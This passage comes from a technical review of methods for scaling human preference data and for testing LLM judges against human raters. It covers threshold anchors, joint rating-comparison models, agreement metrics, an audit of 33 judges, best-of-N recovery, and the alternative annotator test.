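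Their proof also assumes that the thresholds stay fixed, but Goldberger and Rudi note that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different raters. Suppose opinions of an answer have a spread of 1, and raters' personal standards for "acceptable" and "good" also have a spread of 1. If the two are unrelated, the estimated spread is √2 (about 1.41), and the answer looks more controversial than it is. If the raters for one topic are all stricter than the rest, the answers on that topic get lower means instead.

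The experiments don't show how well people apply such thresholds, because models supplied the labels. Existing preference datasets seldom include judgements of this kind, so Fang and colleagues scored the answers with a reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek language models as judges. They set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores, so "good" meant scoring near the top of the dataset, which is still a relative standard.

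Fang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on MultiPref, the dataset with several raters per pair, and added threshold labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for a standard Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a model with means and spreads but no thresholds. But on PPE-P, a test based on human votes, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. The threshold labels also contained information about how a stronger model judged each answer, which could account for some of the gain on RewardBench.

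### Fitting ratings and comparisons together

Choosing a few anchors discards most of the ratings. Researchers who study image quality often keep them all by fitting ratings and comparisons together in one model. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) used this method to merge four image collections, including LIVE, whose seven rating sessions had produced scales that didn't match.

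Their model gives each image one quality score q, which explains both kinds of data. The comparisons follow Thurstone's model. A rating m is converted to a × m + b, which should equal q apart from random error. Each collection has its own a and b, because one may use a scale from 1 to 5 and another a scale from 0 to 100. It also has its own value c for the size of the error, so erratic ratings count for less. The fit looks for the scores and conversion values that maximise

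P(comparisons | q) × P(ratings | q, a, b, c) × P(q),

where P(q) is a mild prior on the scores.

In such a model, even a few ratings can shift the estimates for many items. Once comparisons have fixed the gaps between A, B and C, a low rating for B also lowers the estimates for A and C. Goldberger and Rudi describe the same effect in their model, where a rating of one item can even reverse the estimated order of two others.

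Mikhailiuk and colleagues chose the unit so that people prefer the better of two images 75% of the time when the images are one unit apart. A gap of two units corresponds to 91%. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, adapts the method to the Bradley-Terry model with the same unit. Dividing an ordinary Bradley-Terry gap by ln 3, or 1.10, converts it to this unit, so the gap of 2.22 between A and C becomes 2.0 units.

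The joint model assumes that ratings and comparisons measure the same quality. Mikhailiuk and colleagues tried several curves for the relationship between the two and found that a straight line worked well for images. The assumption may not hold as well for chatbot answers. Some raters in the study by Bansal and colleagues rewarded detail when they rated answers and accuracy when they compared them. A joint model would blend the two criteria into one score, and a good fit to the ratings wouldn't show which criterion had more influence on the score.

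Katoch and colleagues propose a joint model for language-model judges that treats ratings as ordered categories. It estimates the thresholds between neighbouring scores instead of assuming equal steps, along with each judge's strictness and each prompt's difficulty. Including strictness leaves the zero undetermined again, because the chance of each rating depends on the chatbot's ability minus the judge's strictness. Adding 1 to every ability and every strictness therefore changes no prediction. The evaluator has to add a constraint, such as setting the average strictness to 0, and the zero then depends on which judges were on the panel.

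In simulations with 30 chatbots, Katoch and colleagues' joint model usually recovered the correct ranking from fewer judgements than simple averages needed. They measured only the ranking, so the result doesn't show whether the scores were at the right level. They also had to choose how much weight to give each kind of data, and they warn that this choice matters.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proves that in its joint model of comparisons and ratings, A's score relative to B's never falls if the only change to the data is a better result for A against B. This needs proof because adding ratings could in principle cause an answer's relative score to fall after it wins a comparison.

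### Including a fixed reference output

Evaluators can also set a zero without any ratings by including one reference output in the comparisons and fixing its score at 0. Suppose a developer considers answer R just good enough to release, and B beats R in 60% of votes. B then scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Given the gaps from the earlier votes, A scores 1.79 and C scores −0.43, so A and B pass and C fails.

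Image researchers can use the original picture, before any compression or blur, as the reference. Mikhailiuk and colleagues gave every original a score of 0. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues, 2026) did the same for light fields, which are images that record a scene from many viewpoints. Observers first rated each distorted version against the original as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. They then compared pairs of versions they had given the same rating, but only in the two middle categories and at most 200 pairs each. The ratings linked every version to the original, and the comparisons separated versions that had the same rating.

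A reference R fixes the zero of the scale but not the unit, which still depends on how consistently people choose. R also has to be close enough in quality to the answers being judged that it wins some comparisons and loses others. If every answer wins every comparison with R, the votes show that all of them are better than R but not by how much.

Using several references of different quality reduces this risk. In their model-training experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model compare 50 paintings with one another, then froze the resulting scores. The model compared each new painting with only ten of these 50. Scoring 3,000 paintings this way took about 31,000 calls to the model, while comparing every pair would have taken about 4.5 million.

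Chatbots have no equivalent of an undistorted original. A developer could use an older chatbot's answers as the reference, but if that chatbot writes good jokes and poor legal advice, a score of 0 would represent a high standard for jokes and a low one for legal advice.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses rejection as the reference instead. Raters who see several answers may choose one or reject them all, and the model sets the score for rejection at 0. The predicted share of raters who choose an answer with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all options, including rejection. If A scores 1.79 and B scores 0.41, the model predicts that 70% of raters choose A, 18% choose B and 12% reject both. Most raters would accept an answer with a positive score if it were the only one offered.

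The paper acknowledges that what counts as good enough varies with the prompt. People may accept a mediocre joke but not mediocre advice about medication. This suits a developer deciding whether to show an answer, because the answer should meet the standard for its own prompt. But it is a problem for anyone averaging scores across prompts, since the same score can stand for different levels of quality.

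### Checking anchors across topics and raters

The merged image collections are the best evidence on whether scales from different sources can be joined. Mikhailiuk and colleagues collected 6,000 new comparisons from 20 people, many of them between images from different collections, and held some back to test predictions. For the two high-dynamic-range collections, the differences in score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the observed vote shares. An earlier method, which aligned the collections with automatic quality measures instead of new comparisons, reached 0.56.

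They also trained a neural network to learn the relationship between all four collections from the original scores. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's choices between images from different collections. Without direct links between the collections, even a flexible model had little to learn the relationship from. The links also took fairly few comparisons to make, whereas one of the original collections had needed more than 500,000 for its 3,000 images.

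It is less clear that people can compare chatbot answers across topics. People can easily choose the less blurry of two different photographs, but deciding whether a poem is better than a piece of tax advice may not mean much. An evaluator could instead ask some raters to score anchors from several topics. If landscape experts gave the figure-painting anchors an average of 3.4 and figure-painting experts gave them 4.0, the landscape panel would be 0.6 points stricter. A model with a strictness value for each panel could correct this difference, which a shared curve would hide.

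Mahmoudpour and colleagues checked whether their scale held for different raters by running the same procedure in two laboratories. They used each set of scores to predict 3,545 choices made in the first laboratory and calculated the average logarithm of the probability the scores gave to the actual choice, where higher is better. This average was −1.018 for the first laboratory's scores, −1.058 for the second laboratory's, and −1.119 for scores based only on the first laboratory's ratings. The second laboratory's scores therefore predicted the first laboratory's choices better than the first laboratory's ratings alone did.

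But all three results are poor in absolute terms. Giving both options a probability of 50% would score −0.69 if observers always had to choose one of the two. The observers compared only pairs they had already rated as equal, so their choices were unusually hard to predict, and the fitted gaps seem to have been too large for these pairs. The two laboratories agreed fairly well on which version was better, but that doesn't validate the unit.

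Mahmoudpour and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each scene, with that scene's original at 0. Chatbot evaluators who can't link their topics can do the same for each topic and set a separate release threshold for each. They then can't say that the legal answers are better than the medical ones, but the data couldn't support that claim anyway without a link between the topics.

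## Measuring agreement in order, score level and totals

A judge can agree with the human reference on one measure, such as order, and disagree badly on another, such as score level. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, imagine a legal worker scoring five AI-written case summaries from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. The worker gives the summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. A law firm could safely use this judge to pick the best summary, but if it used the judge to estimate how often the AI's drafts are usable, it would get 0% instead of 60%.

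The right measure of agreement therefore depends on what someone will do with the scores, but researchers often choose it based on the scores' format. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 papers and found that most reported correlations when the scores were graded, and accuracy or similar figures when the verdicts were yes/no. Few explained how they had handled ties or missing verdicts, although both can change the result.

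### Order

Pair accuracy measures how often a judge puts two outputs in the same order as people do. The evaluator takes every pair that people scored differently and gives the judge 1 point for the same order, 0 for the reverse and ½ for a tie. The average is the pair accuracy. A judge that guesses gets about 0.5, and so does one that gives every output the same score.

Some papers leave out the judge's ties and report accuracy only on the pairs it decided, which can make a judge look much better than it is. The two figures are related by

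pair accuracy = d × a + (1 − d) / 2,

where d is the share of pairs the judge decided and a is its accuracy on those pairs. In Lyu and Thompson's tests, Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response the same score. It decided only 5.1% of pairs and got 63.1% of those right, so its pair accuracy was 0.051 × 0.631 + 0.949 / 2 = 0.507, barely better than guessing. Evaluators should report d along with pair accuracy.

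This measure ignores pairs that people rated as equal. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows why that can be a problem. Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The human scores differ in 9 of the 15 pairs. The second scorer orders all 9 correctly and the first only 8, so the second has the higher pair accuracy. But it gives different scores to four translations that people consider equally good. If a correctly predicted tie counts as a success, the first scorer gets 14 of the 15 pairs right and the second only 9.

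Deutsch and colleagues recommend counting ties this way for machine translation. In the 2022 WMT competition, up to 53% of pairs had equal human scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Scorers that produce long decimals almost never give two outputs the same score, so the researchers also choose a cut-off for each scorer and treat smaller differences as ties. False differences do no harm when a developer only wants one of the best answers, but they could convince the developer that a new chatbot is better than the old one when users see no difference.

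Rank correlations summarise agreement on the order of a whole set. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the pair accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.65 gives a tau of 0.30. Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The Pearson correlation of the scores also reflects how close the relationship is to a straight line, and one extreme value can dominate it. Deutsch and colleagues give an example in which adding a single extreme point raises the Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82. None of these correlations changes if the judge adds the same number to every score, and all equal 1 for the five case summaries.

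Correlation is undefined when all the scores in a group are the same, and evaluators usually drop such groups from the average. A scorer can therefore raise its average by giving tied scores to the hardest groups. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding a leading translation metric's scores into a few broad bands. Its average correlation rose sharply because many sentences were dropped from the average. Pairwise accuracy with half a point for ties avoids the problem.

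*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, is typical of current practice. It compares its scores with expert assessments of 72 reports and finds average Spearman correlations between 0.777 and 0.833. This is good evidence that the scores rank reports much as experts do, but not that a report with a high score meets the experts' standard.

### Score level

Mean bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and it is −4 for the case summaries. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference. It is 4 here because every judge score is below the human score. If a judge scored half the outputs 2 points too high and the other half 2 points too low, its mean bias would be 0 and its mean absolute error 2.

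The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the judge's scores divided by that of the human scores. For the case summaries it is 1, since both sets of scores cover five consecutive numbers. A low ratio means the judge's scores vary less than the human scores, which the other two measures may not show. For example, a judge that gave every output the average human score would have no mean bias and possibly a modest mean absolute error, but its scores wouldn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

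*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports all these measures for one small judge, GPT-4.1-nano, on 480 chatbot answers. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people, so the results illustrate the measures and are not evidence about human preferences. Although the mean absolute error was only 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's squared errors were slightly larger than if it had given every answer GPT-5's average score. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of the answers, and its scores had only 58% of the spread of the reference scores. It scored 86.3% of answers at 0.85 or higher, compared with 47.9% for GPT-5.

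The same judge was more useful for ordering answers. When it gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half an agreement lowered this to 64.1%, which implies that the judge gave different scores in only about 60% of the pairs.

### Distribution of opinion

When the reference is a soft label, the judge should predict what share of people prefer each answer. If 70% of people prefer answer B and the judge gives B a probability of 0.6, the squared error is (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Evaluators average the squared error over all pairs.

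Often there is only one vote per pair, so the true share is unknown. The Brier score compares the judge's probability p with the vote y, which is 1 if the person chose B and 0 otherwise, and averages (p − y)². If a share s of people prefer B, the expected Brier score is

(p − s)² + s(1 − s).

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. The second term comes from disagreement among people, and no judge can reduce it without knowing who is voting. A score of 0.22 is therefore close to the best possible on questions that divide people 70/30, but poor on questions where nearly everyone agrees. A judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Brier scores can be compared only between judges tested on the same items.

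Expected calibration error checks whether the judge's probabilities match how often people make each choice. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and calculates

Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − p_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in a bin, n is the total, f_b is how often people chose B and p_b is the average predicted probability. Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.9 in 50 pairs and 0.6 in another 50. If people choose B in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

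A judge that always reports the same probability can be perfectly calibrated, as in the earlier example, but squared error penalizes it. Suppose half the pairs are poems, where 60% of people prefer B, and half are legal answers, where 80% do. A judge that always predicts 0.7 has no calibration error, but its average squared error against the soft labels is 0.01.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) also proves that a model can be calibrated for every pair of answers and still be wrong about complete rankings. Suppose users rank three answers, A, B and C, and all six possible orders are equally common. A model gives a probability of 1/3 each to the orders A, B, C and C, B, A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts a 50/50 split for every pair, but it also predicts that two-thirds of users hold one of two opposite rankings, when only one-third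 do.

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, but not always, so accuracy is at best a rough guide to calibration. The relationship was strongest for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions.

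For ratings on an ordered scale, the size of a mistake matters as well. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 60% of people rate an answer 4 and 40% rate it 1. One judge predicts 60% for 4 and 40% for 2, while another predicts 60% for 4 and 40% for 5. Both have the same squared error over the five shares, although the first is much closer to people's ratings. Earth mover's distance measures how far the predicted shares must move along the scale to match the real ones. For the first judge, 40% of the ratings have to move one point, a distance of 0.4. For the second, 40% have to move four points, a distance of 1.6.

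Evaluators should calculate this distance for each output and then average the results. If they compare only the overall distributions of scores, a judge that gives the right scores to the wrong outputs gets a perfect result.

### Win rates, acceptance shares and system rankings

A win rate is the share of prompts on which people prefer one system's answer to another's, with ties usually counted as half. A judge's pair accuracy doesn't determine how well it estimates this share. Suppose people prefer system A on 60 of 100 prompts and system B on the other 40, and the judge agrees with them on 80. If all 20 mistakes are on prompts where people preferred B, the judge's estimate of A's win rate is 80%. If all 20 are on prompts where people preferred A, the estimate is 40%, which makes B the winner. If the judge is wrong on 20% of each kind of prompt, the estimate is 56%.

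The same problem affects acceptance shares. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, people and a judge each accept or reject 100 items. They both accept 40 and both reject 30. The judge also accepts 20 that people reject and rejects 10 that people accept. Its accuracy is 70%, and it accepts 60 items while people accept 50. If the judge instead accepted 10 that people reject and rejected 20 that people accept, its accuracy would still be 70%, but it would accept 50 items while people accepted 60.

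Correlations don't help here. Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes/no data, Pearson's and Spearman's correlations and the standard version of Kendall's tau are equal (0.41 in this example), so reporting all three gives no more evidence than reporting one. Swapping the 20 and the 10 changes neither the correlations nor kappa. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the four counts.

Some judges can also answer "cannot assess". If evaluators drop these cases, the result covers only the items that both the judge and the person gave a verdict on. If they count them as rejections, the acceptance share falls and no longer distinguishes a cautious judge from a strict one. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that evaluators state which method they used and what share of items received a verdict.

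Averaging cancels most of a judge's random mistakes in system rankings, but not a bias towards one system's style. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 chatbots using the scores of two reward models, a publicly available one and one belonging to Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena. On specialist knowledge questions, the ranking from Arena's model correctly predicted 80.6% of new pairs, and the ranking from the public model 77.9%. But the rank correlation with Arena's public leaderboard, which is based on human votes, was 0.874 for Arena's model and 0.247 for the public model.

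The pair figures favour Arena's model because its own scores determined which answer counted as better. They still show that a small difference in pair accuracy can accompany a very large difference in system rankings. An evaluator who wants to rank systems has to compare the judge's ranking with a human one.

### An audit of 33 judges against workers' ratings

Lyu and Thompson tested how much these kinds of agreement differ in practice. They used 45,796 ratings from an existing survey of US workers, who rated AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. On the nine-point scale, 1 meant the response needed complete rework, 7 that it was just good enough without edits, and 9 that it was excellent. The researchers tested 33 judge configurations on 4,501 of the ratings. The configurations came from six families of language models and differed in their prompts, examples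 and training, so they are not 33 independent judges.

All 33 judges ordered responses only slightly better than chance. The median pair accuracy was 0.631, and the best among judges that scored nearly all the responses was 0.658. A simple statistical model based only on which words a response contained reached 0.643, better than the median judge. The comparison somewhat favors the word model, because it was trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings and most of the judges had no such training. The words may also have revealed which AI system wrote a response, since the same systems appeared in the training and test data. Even so, an evaluator who already has thousands of ratings should check whether a language model orders responses better than a simple word model does.

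The judges differed much more in the level of their scores. On average, 29 scored lower than the workers and four scored higher, with a median bias of −1.18 points. These differences had large effects on the share of responses that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean bias | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the workers' ratings | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
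| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word model | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the trained Qwen model ordered responses equally well, but one accepted almost nothing and the other almost everything. Although GPT-OSS-120B had the smallest average bias of any judge, it still accepted 17.3 percentage points more responses than the workers did. Its scores were bunched close to the threshold of 7, so a small upward shift pushed many responses past it.

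These differences also changed the conclusions about occupations. The workers accepted most of the sampled responses in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Opus did so in only one occupation. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the workers' majority in 30.9% of occupations. Calling every occupation acceptable would have done almost as well, disagreeing in 31.3%.

Lyu and Thompson then tried to correct the scores with isotonic regression, which changes the level of scores without reversing their order. They tested the correction on tasks they had not used to fit it. The correction removed nearly all the mean bias, leaving at most 0.003 points, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. The best judge's typical error was 1.85 points, compared with 1.94 for predicting the average every time.

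Counting how many corrected scores reached 7 still gave acceptance shares that were off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Corrected scores lie closer to the average than real ratings do, and the workers' average was 6.97, so many responses with a good chance of a 7 or higher received a corrected score slightly under 7. When the researchers instead fitted the probability that a worker would accept each response, the error in the overall share fell to 0.1 points or less. But a constant that ignored the judge did equally well, so a correct overall share doesn't show that the judge contributed anything.

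They also tested prediction-assisted estimation, which combines a small number of human ratings with a judge's scores for all the responses. Its confidence intervals were wider than those from the human ratings alone at every sample size. A version with uncorrected scores and an adjustable weight changed the standard deviation of the estimates by between −4% and +2%. Larger gains were impossible because the judge's predictions were so weak. If a judge explains 8.5% of the variation, this kind of correction can reduce the standard deviation by at most 1 − √(1 − 0.085) = 4.3%.

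The main weakness of the audit is that each response has only one rating. Some of the unexplained variation must come from differences between workers, but measuring how much would require several workers to rate the same response. The occupation averages are especially unreliable. When Lyu and Thompson divided the workers in each occupation into two groups, the groups' averages were almost unrelated, and the estimated reliability of the full averages was 0.093. By the square-root rule for the reliability ceiling, even a perfect judge would correlate with these averages at only about 0.30.

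Random noise in the ratings can't explain the differences in level, because it averages out over thousands of responses. Workers may have shared a tendency to overlook mistakes that Opus caught, or Opus may have applied a stricter standard than any manager would. In either case, Opus is wrong as a predictor of what workers accept, but the ratings can't show whether the responses were good enough.

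### Pooled and within-prompt agreement

A judge's scores can correlate well with human scores even when it ranks answers to the same prompt in the wrong order. Suppose people score two answers to an easy prompt 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard prompt 2 and 3. A judge scores them 9 and 8, and 3 and 2. The correlation over all four answers is 0.95 because the judge, like the people, scores the answers to the easy prompt much higher, but for each prompt it gives the higher score to the answer people rated lower.

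This matters for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to a prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores when all the answers were pooled. The correlation fell to 0.27 when Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores to measure agreement within prompts.

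The pooled figure depends mostly on differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. It is made up as follows:

pooled r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

The second term is 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06, so a judge that could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt would still have had a pooled correlation of about 0.41.

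The most direct test is to see how good the selected answers are. Landesberg calculated

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best picks − random picks),

using the average reference score of each set of picks. A recovery of 0 means that the judge does no better than chance, and 1 means that it always finds the best answer. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice. Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had the same score.

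Asking the judge to compare answers directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, recovery was lower than with individual scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. Those tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so they don't establish which method is generally better, but developers can't assume that comparisons will help.

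The choice of test answers can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. Developers should test a judge on answers as similar in quality as those it will choose between.

It is unclear how far these results apply to human preferences. The reference scores came from an earlier data release, and Landesberg describes them only as proxies for true quality. A related benchmark in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), also with Chatbot Arena prompts, used GPT-5 as the reference rater. But the arithmetic applies to any reference, and in a further test all five judges had lower correlations within prompts than overall.

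Lyu and Thompson found the opposite failure in their trained Qwen model. When the model was given some rated examples and scored all the responses to a task together, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658. But the correlation between its average scores and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096 across tasks and from 0.254 to 0.087 across occupations. A judge that scores several responses together may spread its scores similarly whether the set is good or bad. Consistent with this, the share of variation in the Qwen model's scores that came from differences between occupations fell from 20.7% to 7.8%.

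The reversal appeared again in a second set of 4,646 ratings, under criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. It was clear only in two versions of this one trained model. In four other models, scoring responses together improved the order without a clear loss in the averages. Those averages also have low reliability, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

Results can also be grouped in other ways. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish between comparing different systems' translations of the same sentence, which tests whether a scorer can choose the best translation, and comparing one system's translations of different sentences, which tests whether it can find the sentences on which that system needs help. When a judge applies a checklist, pooling its results across criteria gives common criteria more weight. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on a common criterion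 and 0.2 on a rare one. Its pooled kappa is about 0.85, while the average of the two kappas is 0.55. The pooled figure hides the low agreement on the rare criterion, which is a serious problem if that criterion is dangerous medical advice.

### Choosing a measure

Lyu and Thompson also tested how much the choice of measure matters when selecting a judge. They repeatedly divided the test tasks in half, selected a judge on one half and checked its acceptance share on the other. Judges selected for pair accuracy missed the workers' acceptance share by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Selecting for the acceptance share reduced the error to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Selecting for the smallest mean bias gave the largest error, 17.3 points, because GPT-OSS-120B always had the smallest. They had already examined all these judges on the same data, so the exact figures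 may not carry over to new data.

| Use of the judge | Measures to report | Measure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best answer to a prompt | Pair accuracy within prompts, share of pairs decided, recovery | Pooled correlation |
| Releasing answers above a threshold | Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections at that threshold | Rank correlation |
| Reporting average quality | Mean bias, overall and for each group in the report | Pair accuracy |
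| Reporting an acceptance share or win rate | Difference from the human share | Mean bias, accuracy |
| Ranking systems | Rank correlation between system averages | Pair accuracy on single outputs |
| Predicting how opinion divides | Squared error against soft labels, calibration error, earth mover's distance | Accuracy against the majority label |

Each of these figures needs a confidence interval. Treating every score as independent makes the interval too narrow, because a judge that misinterprets a prompt will probably misjudge several answers to it. Evaluators should therefore estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts or tasks, with all their answers, instead of single scores.

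## Testing whether a judge can replace a human rater

Suppose Dana, Eve and Finn each compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers, with no tie option. All three agree on 58 pairs. Dana disagrees with the other two on 18 pairs, Eve on 14 and Finn on 10. On average, two of them agree 72% of the time. A judge compares the same pairs and, on average, agrees with a person 73% of the time. If the judge and all three people pick the first and second answers equally often, kappa (agreement beyond chance) averages 0.44 between two people and 0.46 between the judge and a person.

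An evaluator who requires a kappa of 0.6 would reject this judge, but would also have to reject all three people, since even Eve and Finn, who agree most, have a kappa of only 0.52. On an easier task where people reach 0.9, the same evaluator would accept a judge at 0.65, although another person would do much better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that no cut-off suits every task. They suggest checking whether the judge represents a group of raters as well as a member of the group does.

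### The alternative annotator test

The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one rater, say Dana, and scores both her and the judge against the others. For each pair of answers, each score is the share of the other raters who made the same choice. For numeric ratings, the evaluator uses the distance from the others' ratings instead.

When Eve and Finn disagree, the judge and Dana each match one of them, so they tie. The judge does better than Dana only when it agrees with Eve and Finn and she doesn't. In this example, Dana disagrees with both of them on 18 pairs, and the judge sides with them on 14 of those. Dana does better when all three people agree and the judge picks the other answer, which happens on 10 pairs. The remaining 76 pairs are ties, which count for both sides, so the judge is at least as good as Dana on 90 pairs and she is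 at least as good as the judge on 86.

A judge costs much less than a person, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. The judge wins against a rater if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that

ρ_judge > ρ_rater − ε,

where each ρ is the share of items on which that side does at least as well as the other, and ε is the margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

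The evaluator repeats the comparison for each rater. Several tests give the judge several chances to win by luck, so the p-values have to meet stricter limits than the usual 0.05. With three raters, the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. Suppose the judge sides with the majority on 11 of the pairs where Eve stands alone and on 8 of Finn's. With a margin of 0.1, the results are:

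| Rater left out | Judge at least as good | Rater at least as good | p-value | Limit | Judge wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 90% | 86% | 0.003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Eve | 90% | 89% | 0.009 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Finn | 90% | 92% | 0.032 | 0.027 | No |

The judge passes because it wins against at least half of the raters. But with a margin of 0.05 it would beat none of them, and with 0.2 it would beat all three. Calderon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data, where nearly every model failed on every dataset with margins below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with margins above 0.3. The choice of margin is still somewhat arbitrary, but it is easier to justify than a kappa cut-off because the margin is the amount of quality the evaluator would give up for a cheaper rater.

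The result also depends on the number of items. With the same proportions in only 50 pairs, the judge would beat none of the three. A judge may therefore fail the test only because the evaluator collected too little data. In the experiments, models that could pass with a margin of 0.1 typically needed 100 to 150 items.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The exception was a set of chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out expert 77% of the time but didn't win against any of the three experts. Each comparison had only about two expert verdicts, so most of the scores depended on one other expert's choice.

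A judge can also pass the test by giving every item the same rating, if almost all items deserve that rating. In one dataset, 89% of summaries had a majority score of 5 for factual consistency, so a judge that always answers 5 would pass. A small Mistral model passed for consistency partly because it gave mostly 5s, even though its scores across all qualities had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

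### Testing a judge when raters see different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with individual raters, each of whom must rate enough items. Preference data seldom meet this condition, because hundreds of people may contribute only a few choices each, and many datasets don't record who made each choice. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement by comparing panels instead of individuals.

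AltRA-Test draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It then makes a second panel by replacing one of the three ratings, chosen at random, with the judge's. Krippendorff's alpha, which also measures agreement beyond chance, gives a score for each panel. The evaluator repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples,

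α_mixed + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > α_human.

The margin is a tenth of the disagreement among people. If the human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.34, and if it is 0.90, above 0.89. The test is therefore strictest where people agree most. Calderon and colleagues instead suggest the widest margin for experts, because experts' time is expensive. In a dataset of texts rated for how lonely the writer seemed, the human alpha was 0.90. The best judge lowered it to 0.61, so all the judges failed, although a fixed cut-off of 0.6 would have accepted that mixed panel.

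Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the right labels. On tasks with four labels, the test accepted 88% of the judges that made fewer errors than the human raters when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. On these tasks, it accepted about 1% of the judges that made more errors. On tasks with two labels, such as a pairwise choice without ties, it accepted 82% of the better judges even with 200 items, so 100 comparisons are probably too few for that format.

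On real data, 18 models produced 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The judge passed in 71 of them with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each judge. The task mattered more than the model. For example, every judge passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed when rating how persuasive an argument was. Judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111.

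One image dataset also had correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer, but there is nothing comparable to check it against for preferences.

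### Judges that agree more than people do

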